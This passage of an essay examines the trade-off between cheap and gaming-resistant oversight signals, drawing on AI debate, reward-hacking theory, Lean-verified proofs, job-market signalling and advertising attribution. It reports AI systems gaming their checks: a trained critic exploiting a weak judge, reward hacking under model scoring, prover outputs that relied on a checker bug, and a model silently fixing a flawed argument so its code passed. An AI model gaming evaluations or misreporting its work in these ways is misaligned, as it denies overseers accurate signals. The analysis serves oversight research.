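An overseer can also keep a weaker judge and have a stronger model help it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge only 12.5%. The judge saw either the strong model's defence of its own answer or a debate in which a second copy of the strong model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the first.

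Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no significant difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one of the failures, the judge's rate of checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31% when a critic was present. The critic's greater accuracy and the judge's checking plausibly explain when debate helps, but five pairings are too few to establish this well. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so the overseer can skip further rounds.

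In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the strong model to convince the judge, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the score. They averaged eight votes from the judge on each answer to reduce noise. Without a critic, the scores kept rising while the judge got worse at recognising correct answers, and the model's own accuracy peaked and then fell.

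The judge stayed accurate for much longer with a critic. The model peaked at 74.7% correct and stayed near that level. Its peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers scored it with the true answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

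Human time is usually the scarcest resource. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model, that an idealised judge can decide correctly after inspecting only a small part of a debate. Real judges do less well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people without expertise chose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of a strong model. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That is a real gain, especially since about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, but the final share is only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

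Jain and colleagues saved human time by sending people only the hard cases. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual human raters judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the AI had found. At the raters' pace, one human rating per sentence would take about 76 hours for the full set and about 19 hours for the 280 hard sentences.

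Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence made them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, even the evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy.

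## The argument that the two qualities conflict

Rubrics, model judges and debates all make expert judgement go further, but each lets through some errors that a careful expert would catch. There is a general argument that overseers can't avoid this:

1. What the overseer wants has more aspects than any affordable signal covers.
2. Cheaper signals cover fewer of those aspects.
3. Under pressure, agents neglect the aspects that the signal leaves out.
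4. Covering more aspects takes experts, long waiting or experiments.
5. So on a fixed budget, an overseer who wants more gaming resistance has to accept fewer judgements.

In the coding example, tests check only the code's outputs, while an engineer also judges whether other people can read it. An agent trained only on the tests has no reason to write readable code.

The theory of why unmeasured work is neglected is old and well supported. The claims about cost have much less support, and computer-checked mathematics is a clear exception to them.

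### Paying for what can be measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer (the "principal") pays a worker (the "agent") who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another more tiring, a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer may then do better with a small bonus or a fixed salary, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount of both tasks anyway. An overseer with a narrow signal can therefore put less pressure on that signal, an option the five steps leave out.

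In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), the economist George Baker argued that a measure is useful for setting pay only if effort affects the measure and the target in similar ways. It isn't enough for the two to be correlated. An ice-cream seller's takings rise with the temperature, but a bonus for hot days gives the seller no reason to work harder.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes this with geometry. One arrow shows how much each kind of effort adds to the target, another shows how much it adds to the measure, and the angle θ between them is the distortion. In the simplest case, where the worker doesn't mind risk and the cost of each kind of effort grows with its square, even the best bonus captures only cos²θ of the available gain, which is half at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60.

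### Why uncovered aspects lose effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. Their main result needs four axioms: the quality of the work has *N* ≥ 2 aspects, the evaluation covers only *K* < *N* of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has limited effort to divide.

Let *w*ᵢ be the value the overseer places on aspect *i*, and *r*ᵢ the reward the evaluation gives for it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the overseer's real goals, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if each aspect had this effective weight:

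- covered aspects: λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ
- uncovered aspects: (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ

Effort on each aspect has diminishing returns, so the agent spreads its effort until one more unit would add the same weighted quality on any aspect. An uncovered aspect counts for only 1 − λ of its true value, while every covered aspect counts for a larger fraction because it also earns reward. The agent therefore puts less effort into the uncovered aspects than the overseer would choose.

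Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between correctness, which the tests cover, and readability, which they don't. The owner values both equally (*w* = 1), and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The owner would choose a 50–50 split, which gives a total quality of 14.1. With λ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for correctness, the effective weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. The agent splits its effort 80–20, and total quality falls to 13.4. Doubling the reward moves the split to 90–10 and lowers the total to 12.6.

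Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", the effective weight divided by the true value, to predict which aspects will get too much effort. One of their corollaries states that a covered aspect is over-supplied whenever its index exceeds 1, but this doesn't always hold, because the aspects share one effort budget. With three equally valued aspects, λ = 0.5 and indices of 1.1, 10 and 0.5, the first aspect gets about 1% of the effort in the square-root example, when it should get a third. An overseer can reliably use the index to identify the uncovered aspects as under-supplied, but not to predict which covered aspects will be over-supplied.

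### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that effort on one aspect never improves another. Wang and Huang concede that real aspects can be linked, but argue that neglect persists as long as some of the links are imperfect. The coding example shows that neglect can disappear even when the link is imperfect. Suppose each unit of effort on correctness also improves readability as much as half a unit spent on it directly, perhaps because the agent has to understand the code to get it right. The owner would now want all 100 units spent on correctness, and the agent would choose the same, even though the tests still don't cover readability and direct effort would still improve it. Links can also be harmful, as when an agent passes tests by adding special cases that make the code harder to read.

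The proof also doesn't show that signals requiring few resources cover less. Wang and Huang consider resources only in a second result, about agents that use many tools, where they assume that each separately evaluated aspect requires at least a fixed amount. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create 55 aspects and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator with enough resources for five aspects per tool covers 91% of the aspects with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

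The cost in this assumption comes mostly from designing and maintaining a check, not from making each judgement. Once someone has written a test, it can run a million times. Spending more on a check doesn't guarantee wide coverage, since even a large drug trial can measure the wrong outcome.

Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score gives only one dimension of feedback and leaves almost all of quality uncontrolled. But one score can depend on many aspects of quality. If the score equaled the overseer's own valuation, the sum of each aspect's quality times its weight *w*ᵢ, every effective weight would be λ*w*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ and there would be no distortion. Such a score is hard to find in practice. In the coding example, long-run results come closest, but they are slow and sparse.

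### How much weight to give a noisy signal

Overseers often have several imperfect signals and must decide how much weight to give each. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In the paper's setup, a designer publishes a score, and an AI laboratory then decides how to improve its model.

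The laboratory chooses amounts of effort *a*, such as more training data of various kinds. Its results on the test items are *y* = *Aa* + ε, where *A* describes how effort turns into results and ε is random error with covariance Σ. Effort costs ½*a*ᵀ*Ca*. The designer's score is *v*ᵀ*y*, where *v* holds the weights on the items. The laboratory dislikes uncertain results, to a degree *r*, so it maximises

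*v*ᵀ*Aa* − ½*a*ᵀ*Ca* − (*r*/2)*v*ᵀΣ*v*.

The best effort is *a* = *C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*, which gives average results of *Mv*, where *M* = *AC*⁻¹*A*ᵀ. The matrix *M* records how cheaply each item improves and also how far work on one item improves another, so this model allows the links that Wang and Huang leave out. If *w* is the value to society of better results on each item, the designer maximises that value minus the costs of effort and risk:

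*w*ᵀ*Mv* − ½*v*ᵀ*Mv* − (*r*/2)*v*ᵀΣ*v*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (*M* + *r*Σ)*v* = *Mw*, so the best weights are

*v*\* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*.

For a single item with improvability *x* and error variance *s*, this becomes *v*\* = *xw*/(*x* + *rs*). If *x* = *r* = 1, a precise but poorly aligned signal (*w* = 0.3, *s* = 0.1) gets a weight of 0.3/1.1, or 0.27. A well-aligned but noisy one (*w* = 1, *s* = 4) gets 1/5, or 0.20.

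The precise signal gets more weight, even though success on it is worth less than a third as much, because the laboratory is risk-averse. A heavy weight on a noisy item makes the laboratory's reward depend more on chance, and the designer treats that risk as a drawback. If the laboratory didn't mind risk, the weights would be 0.3 on the precise signal and 1 on the noisy one. The two weights are equal at a risk aversion of about 0.64.

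The noisy signal is nevertheless more useful than the precise one, despite its lower weight. At the best weight, a signal's net benefit is ½*xwv*\*, which is 0.04 for the precise signal and 0.10 for the noisy one. A designer who dropped the signal with the lower weight would therefore lose the larger benefit.

Averaging four independent readings would cut the noisy signal's variance from 4 to 1 and raise its weight to 0.5. But some of the noise comes from randomness in training the model, and scoring the same model again doesn't remove it.

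The formula suits a laboratory deciding where to invest. It applies less directly to a training procedure, which isn't risk-averse and needs more samples when the signal is noisy. The value *w* also stays the same however hard the laboratory optimizes for the signal, so the model can't represent a signal that works at first and then fails.

Haupt and colleagues estimated rough versions of these quantities for a collection of common benchmarks. Three of them, HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, were noticeably noisier than the rest, and their creators had selected questions that simple shortcuts fail to answer. This is weak evidence that resistance to gaming can reduce precision. But the noise estimates come from models with only 410 million parameters, whose answers to many of the harder questions may have been random.

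### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest counterexample to the five-step argument comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Anthropic's AI model Claude had helped to find. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

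*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted the whole 17-million-line proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. No panel of experts could read that many lines in a day. Yet the verdict is also extremely hard to game, because a proof passes only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and confident wording and tidy presentation have no effect on the result.

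This is possible because mathematicians can state the target completely. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals zero) has a real part of ½, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. In Lean, that takes about one line, on top of definitions in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before any proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof. If the overseer wants to know only whether the hypothesis is true, the check covers the whole target. Wang and Huang mention formal verification as a case where their result may not apply, though they consider full coverage unrealistic for AI in general.

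Experts were still needed, but they did most of their work beforehand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib has more than 700 contributors and over 100,000 definitions. Every later proof can use that work, so the effort per proof keeps falling. Writing formal proofs has also become faster. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Although proofs can be written faster, it is no easier to pass off a false proof as a true one.

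But the checking software can have bugs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe an error in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a finished proof. At least three "proofs" by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's central checker and its alternatives in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. That is compatible with the DeepSeek case, since training can reward an accidental success even if the model wasn't looking for a loophole.

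Lean users respond by running several checkers that different people wrote, hoping that no two share a bug. Breitner's own checker, one of those used on the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

The same idea could work for weaker checks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a bound on the share of claims that an agent can profitably fake. If check *k* catches a false claim with probability *s*ₖ and the checks err independently, the bound is the product of all the miss rates, (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) and so on. Three checks that each use few resources and catch 80% of fakes together miss 0.8%, while one resource-intensive check that catches 99% misses 1%. An overseer could then increase resistance to gaming without checking fewer claims.

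The bound assumes that the checks make independent errors, but model judges often make the same mistakes. If 5% of fakes pass all three checks because of a shared flaw, adding more checks with that flaw can't bring the miss rate below 5%. The bound also assumes that the agent can't tell which fakes will pass, but an agent that gets a million attempts can reuse whichever trick worked.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

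A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a mistake that is easy to miss. Its two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

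That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. An accidentally easy statement is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible-looking Lean version is trivially true, because it only requires that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as high, and one can always choose the same point. A computer would accept a proof of this version at once, but the accepted proof would be no evidence for the real theorem.

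Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically searched about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants for such defects. The search produced 4,833 warnings, and a computer could confirm the fault in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. Many variants contain the same problems, so these figures are not an error rate. AI review doesn't reliably catch such defects either. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three false statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI that had written them. A person found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

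Some formal statements take much more effort to read than others. Xena mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Someone also has to compare the formal statement with the claim it accompanies. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so.

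An output can also pass a check that doesn't test what the overseer wanted to know. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model an argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, but the argument factorised the expression wrongly. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors without saying so, and the code passed. The code proves the statement, but a teacher who used the pass to mark the written argument would give full marks to a wrong answer.

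Human understanding of a proof is a separate target from its correctness. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page draft that explains the Riemann proof to human readers. Two days after the proof's release, the draft still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't fully prove, although the computer had already checked the whole argument. For most software, and for nearly all advice or research, nobody can write down the target as completely as the Riemann hypothesis, so the overseer must still rely on signals that leave something out.

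### The cost of faking and the cost of reading

The five steps also treat the effort a signal requires as a single quantity, though it may be split between the person who produces the signal and the person who checks it. An employer can read a degree certificate in seconds, but the applicant spent years earning it. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that such a signal can separate able workers from weaker ones even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as able workers find it easier to complete.

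Suppose employers pay 2 to people with a certificate and 1 to everyone else. A course of length *y* takes effort equivalent to *y*/2 in pay for an able worker and *y* for a weaker worker. The extra pay is 1, so weaker workers stay away if *y* is above 1, and able workers enrol if *y* is below 2. Any length between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, and employers pay nothing to find out which workers are able.

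If a new tool cuts the weaker worker's cost to 0.6*y*, the course has to be longer than 1.67 to keep weaker workers out, so able workers must put in more effort to prove they are able. If the tool cuts the cost to *y*/2, the two groups face the same cost and no course length separates them. Employers can still read the certificate as easily as before, but they can no longer use it to tell the two groups apart. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) derive a similar result for tests of job applicants when AI becomes good enough at the routine part of the work. Their data come from programming competitions held before ChatGPT, so they can't show this happening in practice.

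Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, come closer to observing it. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how well it fitted the particular job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers spent only a minute and a half on average reading the advertisement and writing the proposal. Even so, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of $25.67.

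Employers had good reason to care, because among the workers they hired, each extra point on the scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Effort explained much of this link, since workers who spent longer on the application tended to write better proposals and do better work.

In April 2023 the website added a button that writes proposals. Proposals written with this tool scored 11.9 on average in the later data, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on the tool's proposals got lower scores. By 2024 a better proposal was worth only $14.85 to an applicant, and its score no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well. The later sample is smaller, but its margin of error is narrow enough to exclude a link as strong as the earlier one. Time spent on the application still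 predicted good work almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer see it in the proposal.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by building a model of the earlier market and removing the proposals from it. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These predictions are for a market with no written signal, but real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

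Employers needed about as much effort to read a proposal in 2024 as in 2021, so proposals became easier to game because of a change on the applicants' side. An overseer can therefore use for years a signal that is both easy to evaluate and hard to game, and then lose it when agents gain a new ability.

Employers can turn to evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can offer both written work and such trials. Trials separate able applicants from weaker ones more effectively, but the employer can supervise only a limited amount of trial work. Once that limit is reached, able applicants must add written work, and they need more of it as AI makes imitation easier. The employer may still learn who is able, but the extra effort can outweigh the savings from AI.

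## Advertising: clicks, credited sales and randomised experiments

An employer on Freelancer.com eventually finds out whether a hired worker did the job well, but an advertiser who sees a customer buy something may still not know whether the ad affected the purchase. The advertiser's target is profit from sales that would not have happened without the ad, and most proxies for this profit are much easier to collect.

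Impressions count how often an ad appeared on a screen. They are available at once, but they don't show whether anyone noticed the ad. Clicks show at least some interest. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, give 0.2% as a typical click rate for a display ad, so 100,000 impressions lead to roughly 200 visits to the advertiser's website. Some of those visitors would have come anyway, by typing in the address or following an unpaid search result.

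Advertisers can also count sales and use a rule to decide which ad gets the credit. Under the common last-click rule, the last ad the customer clicked before buying gets all of it. If someone discovers a product through a video ad and later clicks a search ad before buying it, the video ad gets no credit.

None of these records shows *incremental* sales, which are the sales the ad caused. To estimate them, an advertiser has to withhold the ad from a random group of people and compare their purchases with everyone else's.

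Suppose a shop splits 200,000 people at random into two equal groups. It spends $4,000 on advertising to one group and shows the other no ads. The first group makes 1,000 purchases and the second makes 900, so the ads caused about 100. But 400 of the buyers in the first group clicked an ad before buying, and the last-click report credits the ads with all 400 sales. If each sale earns $20 before advertising costs, the credited sales bring in $8,000, a return of 100%, while the sales the ads caused bring in about $2,000, a return of about −50%.

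Last-click credit can also be too low. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment on Yahoo with 1.6 million customers of a large North American retailer. An estimated 78% of the ads' effect on sales came from people who never clicked, and 93% of it came from purchases in physical shops. Konitzer's *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) models people who see a product on one platform and buy it on another they trust more. If 30% of buyers do this and the advertiser can't trace their purchases, the measured return is 70% of the true one. An experiment avoids both errors if it counts every purchase in each group, wherever it was made.

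### eBay switches off its search ads

In 2012 eBay was paying search engines for every click on its ads, including ads shown to people who searched for "ebay shoes". It then stopped paying for ads on searches that contained its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but continued on Google as a comparison. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014) report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that eBay kept 99.5% of the clicks, because people used the free link to its site instead.

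A larger experiment covered Google searches that didn't mention eBay, such as "used gibson les paul". eBay switched off its ads on these searches for 60 days in about 30% of US media markets, chosen partly at random and partly to match the sales trends of comparison markets. Sales credited to the ads fell by more than 72% in the affected markets, but total sales hardly changed. The ads had added an estimated 0.66% to sales, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

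Blake and colleagues then calculated the return on eBay's ad spending in different ways. A simple statistical analysis of spending and sales, similar to common industry practice, gave 4,173%, or 1,632% after adjusting for date and region. The experiment gave −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. The first two figures were so high because eBay paid for each click. When more people wanted to buy things, more of them searched and clicked, so spending and sales rose together even if the ads changed nothing.

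eBay's accounts were confidential, so the calculation uses public estimates of its revenue and advertising costs. It also covers only the short term and would miss the value of a new customer who stayed for years.

eBay's ads increased new registrations and raised purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year, but had no significant effect on more frequent buyers. Those frequent buyers accounted for most of the credited sales and most of the spending. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year arrived through a paid ad for about 4% of their purchases, and eBay paid for those clicks too. A little-known company might get a much better return from such ads.

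Even a randomised experiment would have made eBay's campaign look effective if it had measured only clicks. More than half of the lost paid clicks did not come back through other routes, so the ads were causing extra clicks, but those clicks led to hardly any extra sales.

### Errors that need no cheating

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether better data about customers could make experiments unnecessary, using 663 experiments at Facebook and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. Facebook randomly split each advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Whenever the ad won the auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead, so control users saw what they would have seen without the campaign.

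To imitate an ordinary campaign, the researchers set the control groups aside and compared people in the test groups who had seen the ad with those who hadn't. They used two methods to adjust for differences between viewers and non-viewers. Matching compares people who were about equally likely to see the ad. Double machine learning predicts who will see the ad and who will buy, then measures any link between seeing and buying that the predictions don't explain. The table shows the median estimate of how much the ads raised each kind of action.

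| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases and other final steps, the median from the better of the two methods was almost five times as high as the median from the experiments. Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the statistics. Whether someone sees an ad depends on the details of each auction, including the rival bids and Facebook's latest prediction of what that person will do. Platforms don't usually keep all of these details, and individual advertisers generally know even less.

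Part of the error arises because people have to be online to see an ad, and people who are more active online do more of everything there. Lewis and colleagues call this activity bias. On the day of one Yahoo campaign, people who saw the ad made about twice as many searches related to the brand as usual. But a random control group, who saw an unrelated ad, showed almost the same increase, and the ad's true effect was to raise searches by 5.1%.

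A standard discount wouldn't correct such errors, because they can go in either direction. In the experiment with the North American retailer, people who used Yahoo heavily tended to buy less from the retailer anyway, so a comparison of people who saw the ads with people who didn't suggested that the ads had reduced sales. This apparent reduction was three times as large as the increase measured in the experiment.

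Without anyone cheating, a delivery system that sends ads to likely buyers will collect plenty of credited sales even if it never changes anyone's mind, and an advertiser who rewards credited sales will give it more money. Others exploit the rule knowingly. In Digiday's *‘Brands turn a blind eye’*, an anonymous former agency executive says that agencies bought ads to collect last-touch credit because bonuses depended on the scores, and that clients often knew. This is one person's account, but the incentive is clear, and the sales report would look much the same whether or not the gaming was deliberate.

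### Affiliates who took credit for other people's sales

Affiliate marketing seemed to remove the risk of paying for clicks that lead to no sales, because the merchant pays only when a customer buys something. An affiliate is a website, such as a travel blog, that links to a merchant and earns a commission, perhaps 10% of the price, when a reader follows the link and makes a purchase. *The Economist* called this arrangement "the holy grail of online advertising" in 2005, as Edelman and Brandi (2015) note in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*.

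The affiliate tracking system records only that a referral came before a purchase. Some affiliates got it to record referrals that customers had never chosen to follow, and targeted people who were already likely to buy. The customers and their payments were real, but the affiliates had done nothing to bring in the sales.

eBay's two highest-paid affiliates did this. According to court documents, eBay paid Shawn Hogan more than $15 million and Brian Dunning more than $5 million in 2006 and 2007. Prosecutors alleged that Hogan's referrals were worthless because the users would have come to eBay anyway. Both men pleaded guilty, and received prison sentences of five and 15 months.

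In early 2012, Edelman and Brandi used software to search for affiliates claiming commissions they had not earned. It loaded more than 2 million web pages and found 4,815 such affiliates, who claimed commissions from 2,446 of the 4,523 merchants it checked. Some of these affiliates used practices that part of the industry tolerated, but the search for each merchant was brief and probably missed many others.

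Two brothers placed orders worth about $23.7 million with the retailer Nordstrom, knowing that it would cancel them, and received about $1.1 million through a rebate site because Nordstrom paid commission even on cancelled orders. Nordstrom could have prevented this by paying only for completed sales. That rule wouldn't stop an affiliate from claiming commission on a genuine sale it didn't cause, because the merchant doesn't know whether the customer would have bought without the affiliate.

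eBay could have run a randomised experiment, refusing Hogan's referrals in randomly chosen regions and comparing sales there with sales elsewhere. If the referrals were as worthless as prosecutors alleged, refusing them would not have reduced sales. An affiliate can falsely claim credit for a sale much more easily than it can make a merchant's total sales fall in the regions where the merchant drops it.

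Affiliate networks, which connect merchants with affiliates and track the sales, were best placed to notice the fraud because they had the most complete data, but they also had a reason to overlook it. At list price, one large network charged merchants $30 for every $100 of commission, so it earned more when affiliates claimed more. Edelman and Brandi found that outside specialists were best at excluding affiliates who broke clear rules, while merchants' own staff were better at excluding those whose practices were borderline. They attribute the second result to employees' stronger incentive to protect the merchant's profits.

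### Why a good experiment needs millions of people

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, which together involved $2.8 million of digital advertising. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser could not rule out either a serious loss or a large profit.

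Lewis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with figures typical of retail experiments at Yahoo. Over two weeks, the average customer spends $7, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. In their example, a campaign costs 14 cents per person and raises sales by 5%, or 35 cents. At a profit margin of 50%, the extra sales bring in 17.5 cents, a return of 25% on the cost of the campaign.

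The experiment has to detect those 35 cents among differences of $75. With *N* people in each group, the expected *t*-statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error, is

*t* = √(*N*/2) × 0.35/75.

With a million people in each group, the *t*-statistic is 3.30, which is strong evidence that the ads had an effect. With 100,000 in each group, it is only 1.04, and the experiment will usually fail to detect the effect.

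Finding out whether the ads paid for themselves is harder still. With a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference in sales is $75 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 10.6 cents. That is 5.3 cents of profit, or 38% of what the ads cost. If the estimate equals the true return of 25%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −49% to 99%.

A campaign that only breaks even raises sales by 28 cents per person, 7 cents less than this one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the advertiser needs about 18 million people in each group for two weeks, or 72 million person-weeks in total. The requirement varies with the product and the campaign, but Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks. In this example, the ads would cost about $2.5 million, and the advertiser would give up about $630,000 in profit by withholding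 a successful campaign from the control group.

Running the experiment for longer may not help, because the effect of an ad tends to fade while unrelated purchases keep adding noise. Estimating the effect without randomising is also risky, because the effect is small relative to the variation in purchases. If a hidden difference between people who see an ad and people who don't explained just 0.01% of that variation, it would amount to about $1.50 per person, four times the effect of the ads.

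Advertising therefore supports the claim that a signal which is harder to game yields fewer judgements. The limit here is mainly the number of customers, not a shortage of experts, because each customer's purchases reveal so little about the ads' effect. Facebook charges advertisers nothing extra for its experiments, and shops record their sales anyway. A company with tens of millions of customers can get answers that a small shop can't, however much the shop spends.

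### What advertisers use in 2026

Most large advertisers now run some experiments. IAB's *State of Data 2026* (2026), an advertising trade body's survey of 430 decision-makers at American brands and agencies, found that 76% used incrementality tests. EMARKETER's *Incrementality takes center stage, but there's still work to be done* gives a figure of 52% for July 2025. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap doesn't measure growth, but Forrester's *AI Moves Marketing Measurement From Insights To Action* reports a substantial rise between 2025 and 2026.

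Companies typically run only three to five such tests a year, according to IAB, and often use the tools built into advertising platforms. These tools are convenient, but they leave the seller of the ads to measure how well the ads work. In 2020 Facebook disclosed that a bug in its experiment system had given advertisers incorrect figures for about a year.

Google says companies can now run incrementality experiments with budgets as low as $5,000. In the retail example, that would pay for ads to about 36,000 people. With a control group of the same size, the confidence interval would extend about 390 percentage points on either side of the estimated return. A small experiment can be more useful when the ads have a larger effect or the outcome varies less.

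Everyday decisions still depend heavily on credited sales. IAB describes platform-level, first-touch and last-touch methods as the dominant ways to assign credit, and Google says too many companies still give all of it to the last click. Rijo (2026), in *Only 9% of brands say they excel at unified measurement, Winterberry finds*, reports that 93% of 121 senior American marketers use the advertising platforms' own reports. The company Lifesight paid for that survey.

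TikTok compared the number of new users credited to its own ads with estimates from experiments (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Attributed, But Not Incremental*). In eight comparisons from two markets, the credited number was too high by 179% to 334%. TikTok still uses the credited number every day, corrected using experiments, because experiments are too slow and costly to cover every channel all the time. Companies can also use past experiments to predict the results of new campaigns from cheap metrics, as Konitzer describes.

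Clicks remain useful for narrower choices. Lewis and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that the ad with the higher click rate is better when comparing similar ads from the same company. Clicks also arrive fast enough for software to adjust a campaign while it runs. Moving whole budgets based on credited sales is riskier. Engage's *Il last-click non conviene* (2026) covers Politecnico di Milano research on last-click measurement, in which readjusting budgets did worse than leaving them alone in about four out of ten markets.

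In a survey of 233 marketers by the data company Funnel, 36% said they kept paying for channels they believed were ineffective because the numbers looked too good (Rijo, 2026, *36% of marketers keep funding channels they think don't work, Funnel finds*).

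## Education: test scores and later life

Parents and governments want schools to teach what pupils will still know and use years later. Officials can't wait that long to judge a school, so they rely on tests, which give almost every pupil a score each year. An advertiser can check its credited sales by withholding ads from a random group of customers. Officials can rarely exempt a random group of schools from a testing law in the same way, but they can compare scores on the test that carries consequences with scores on one that doesn't.

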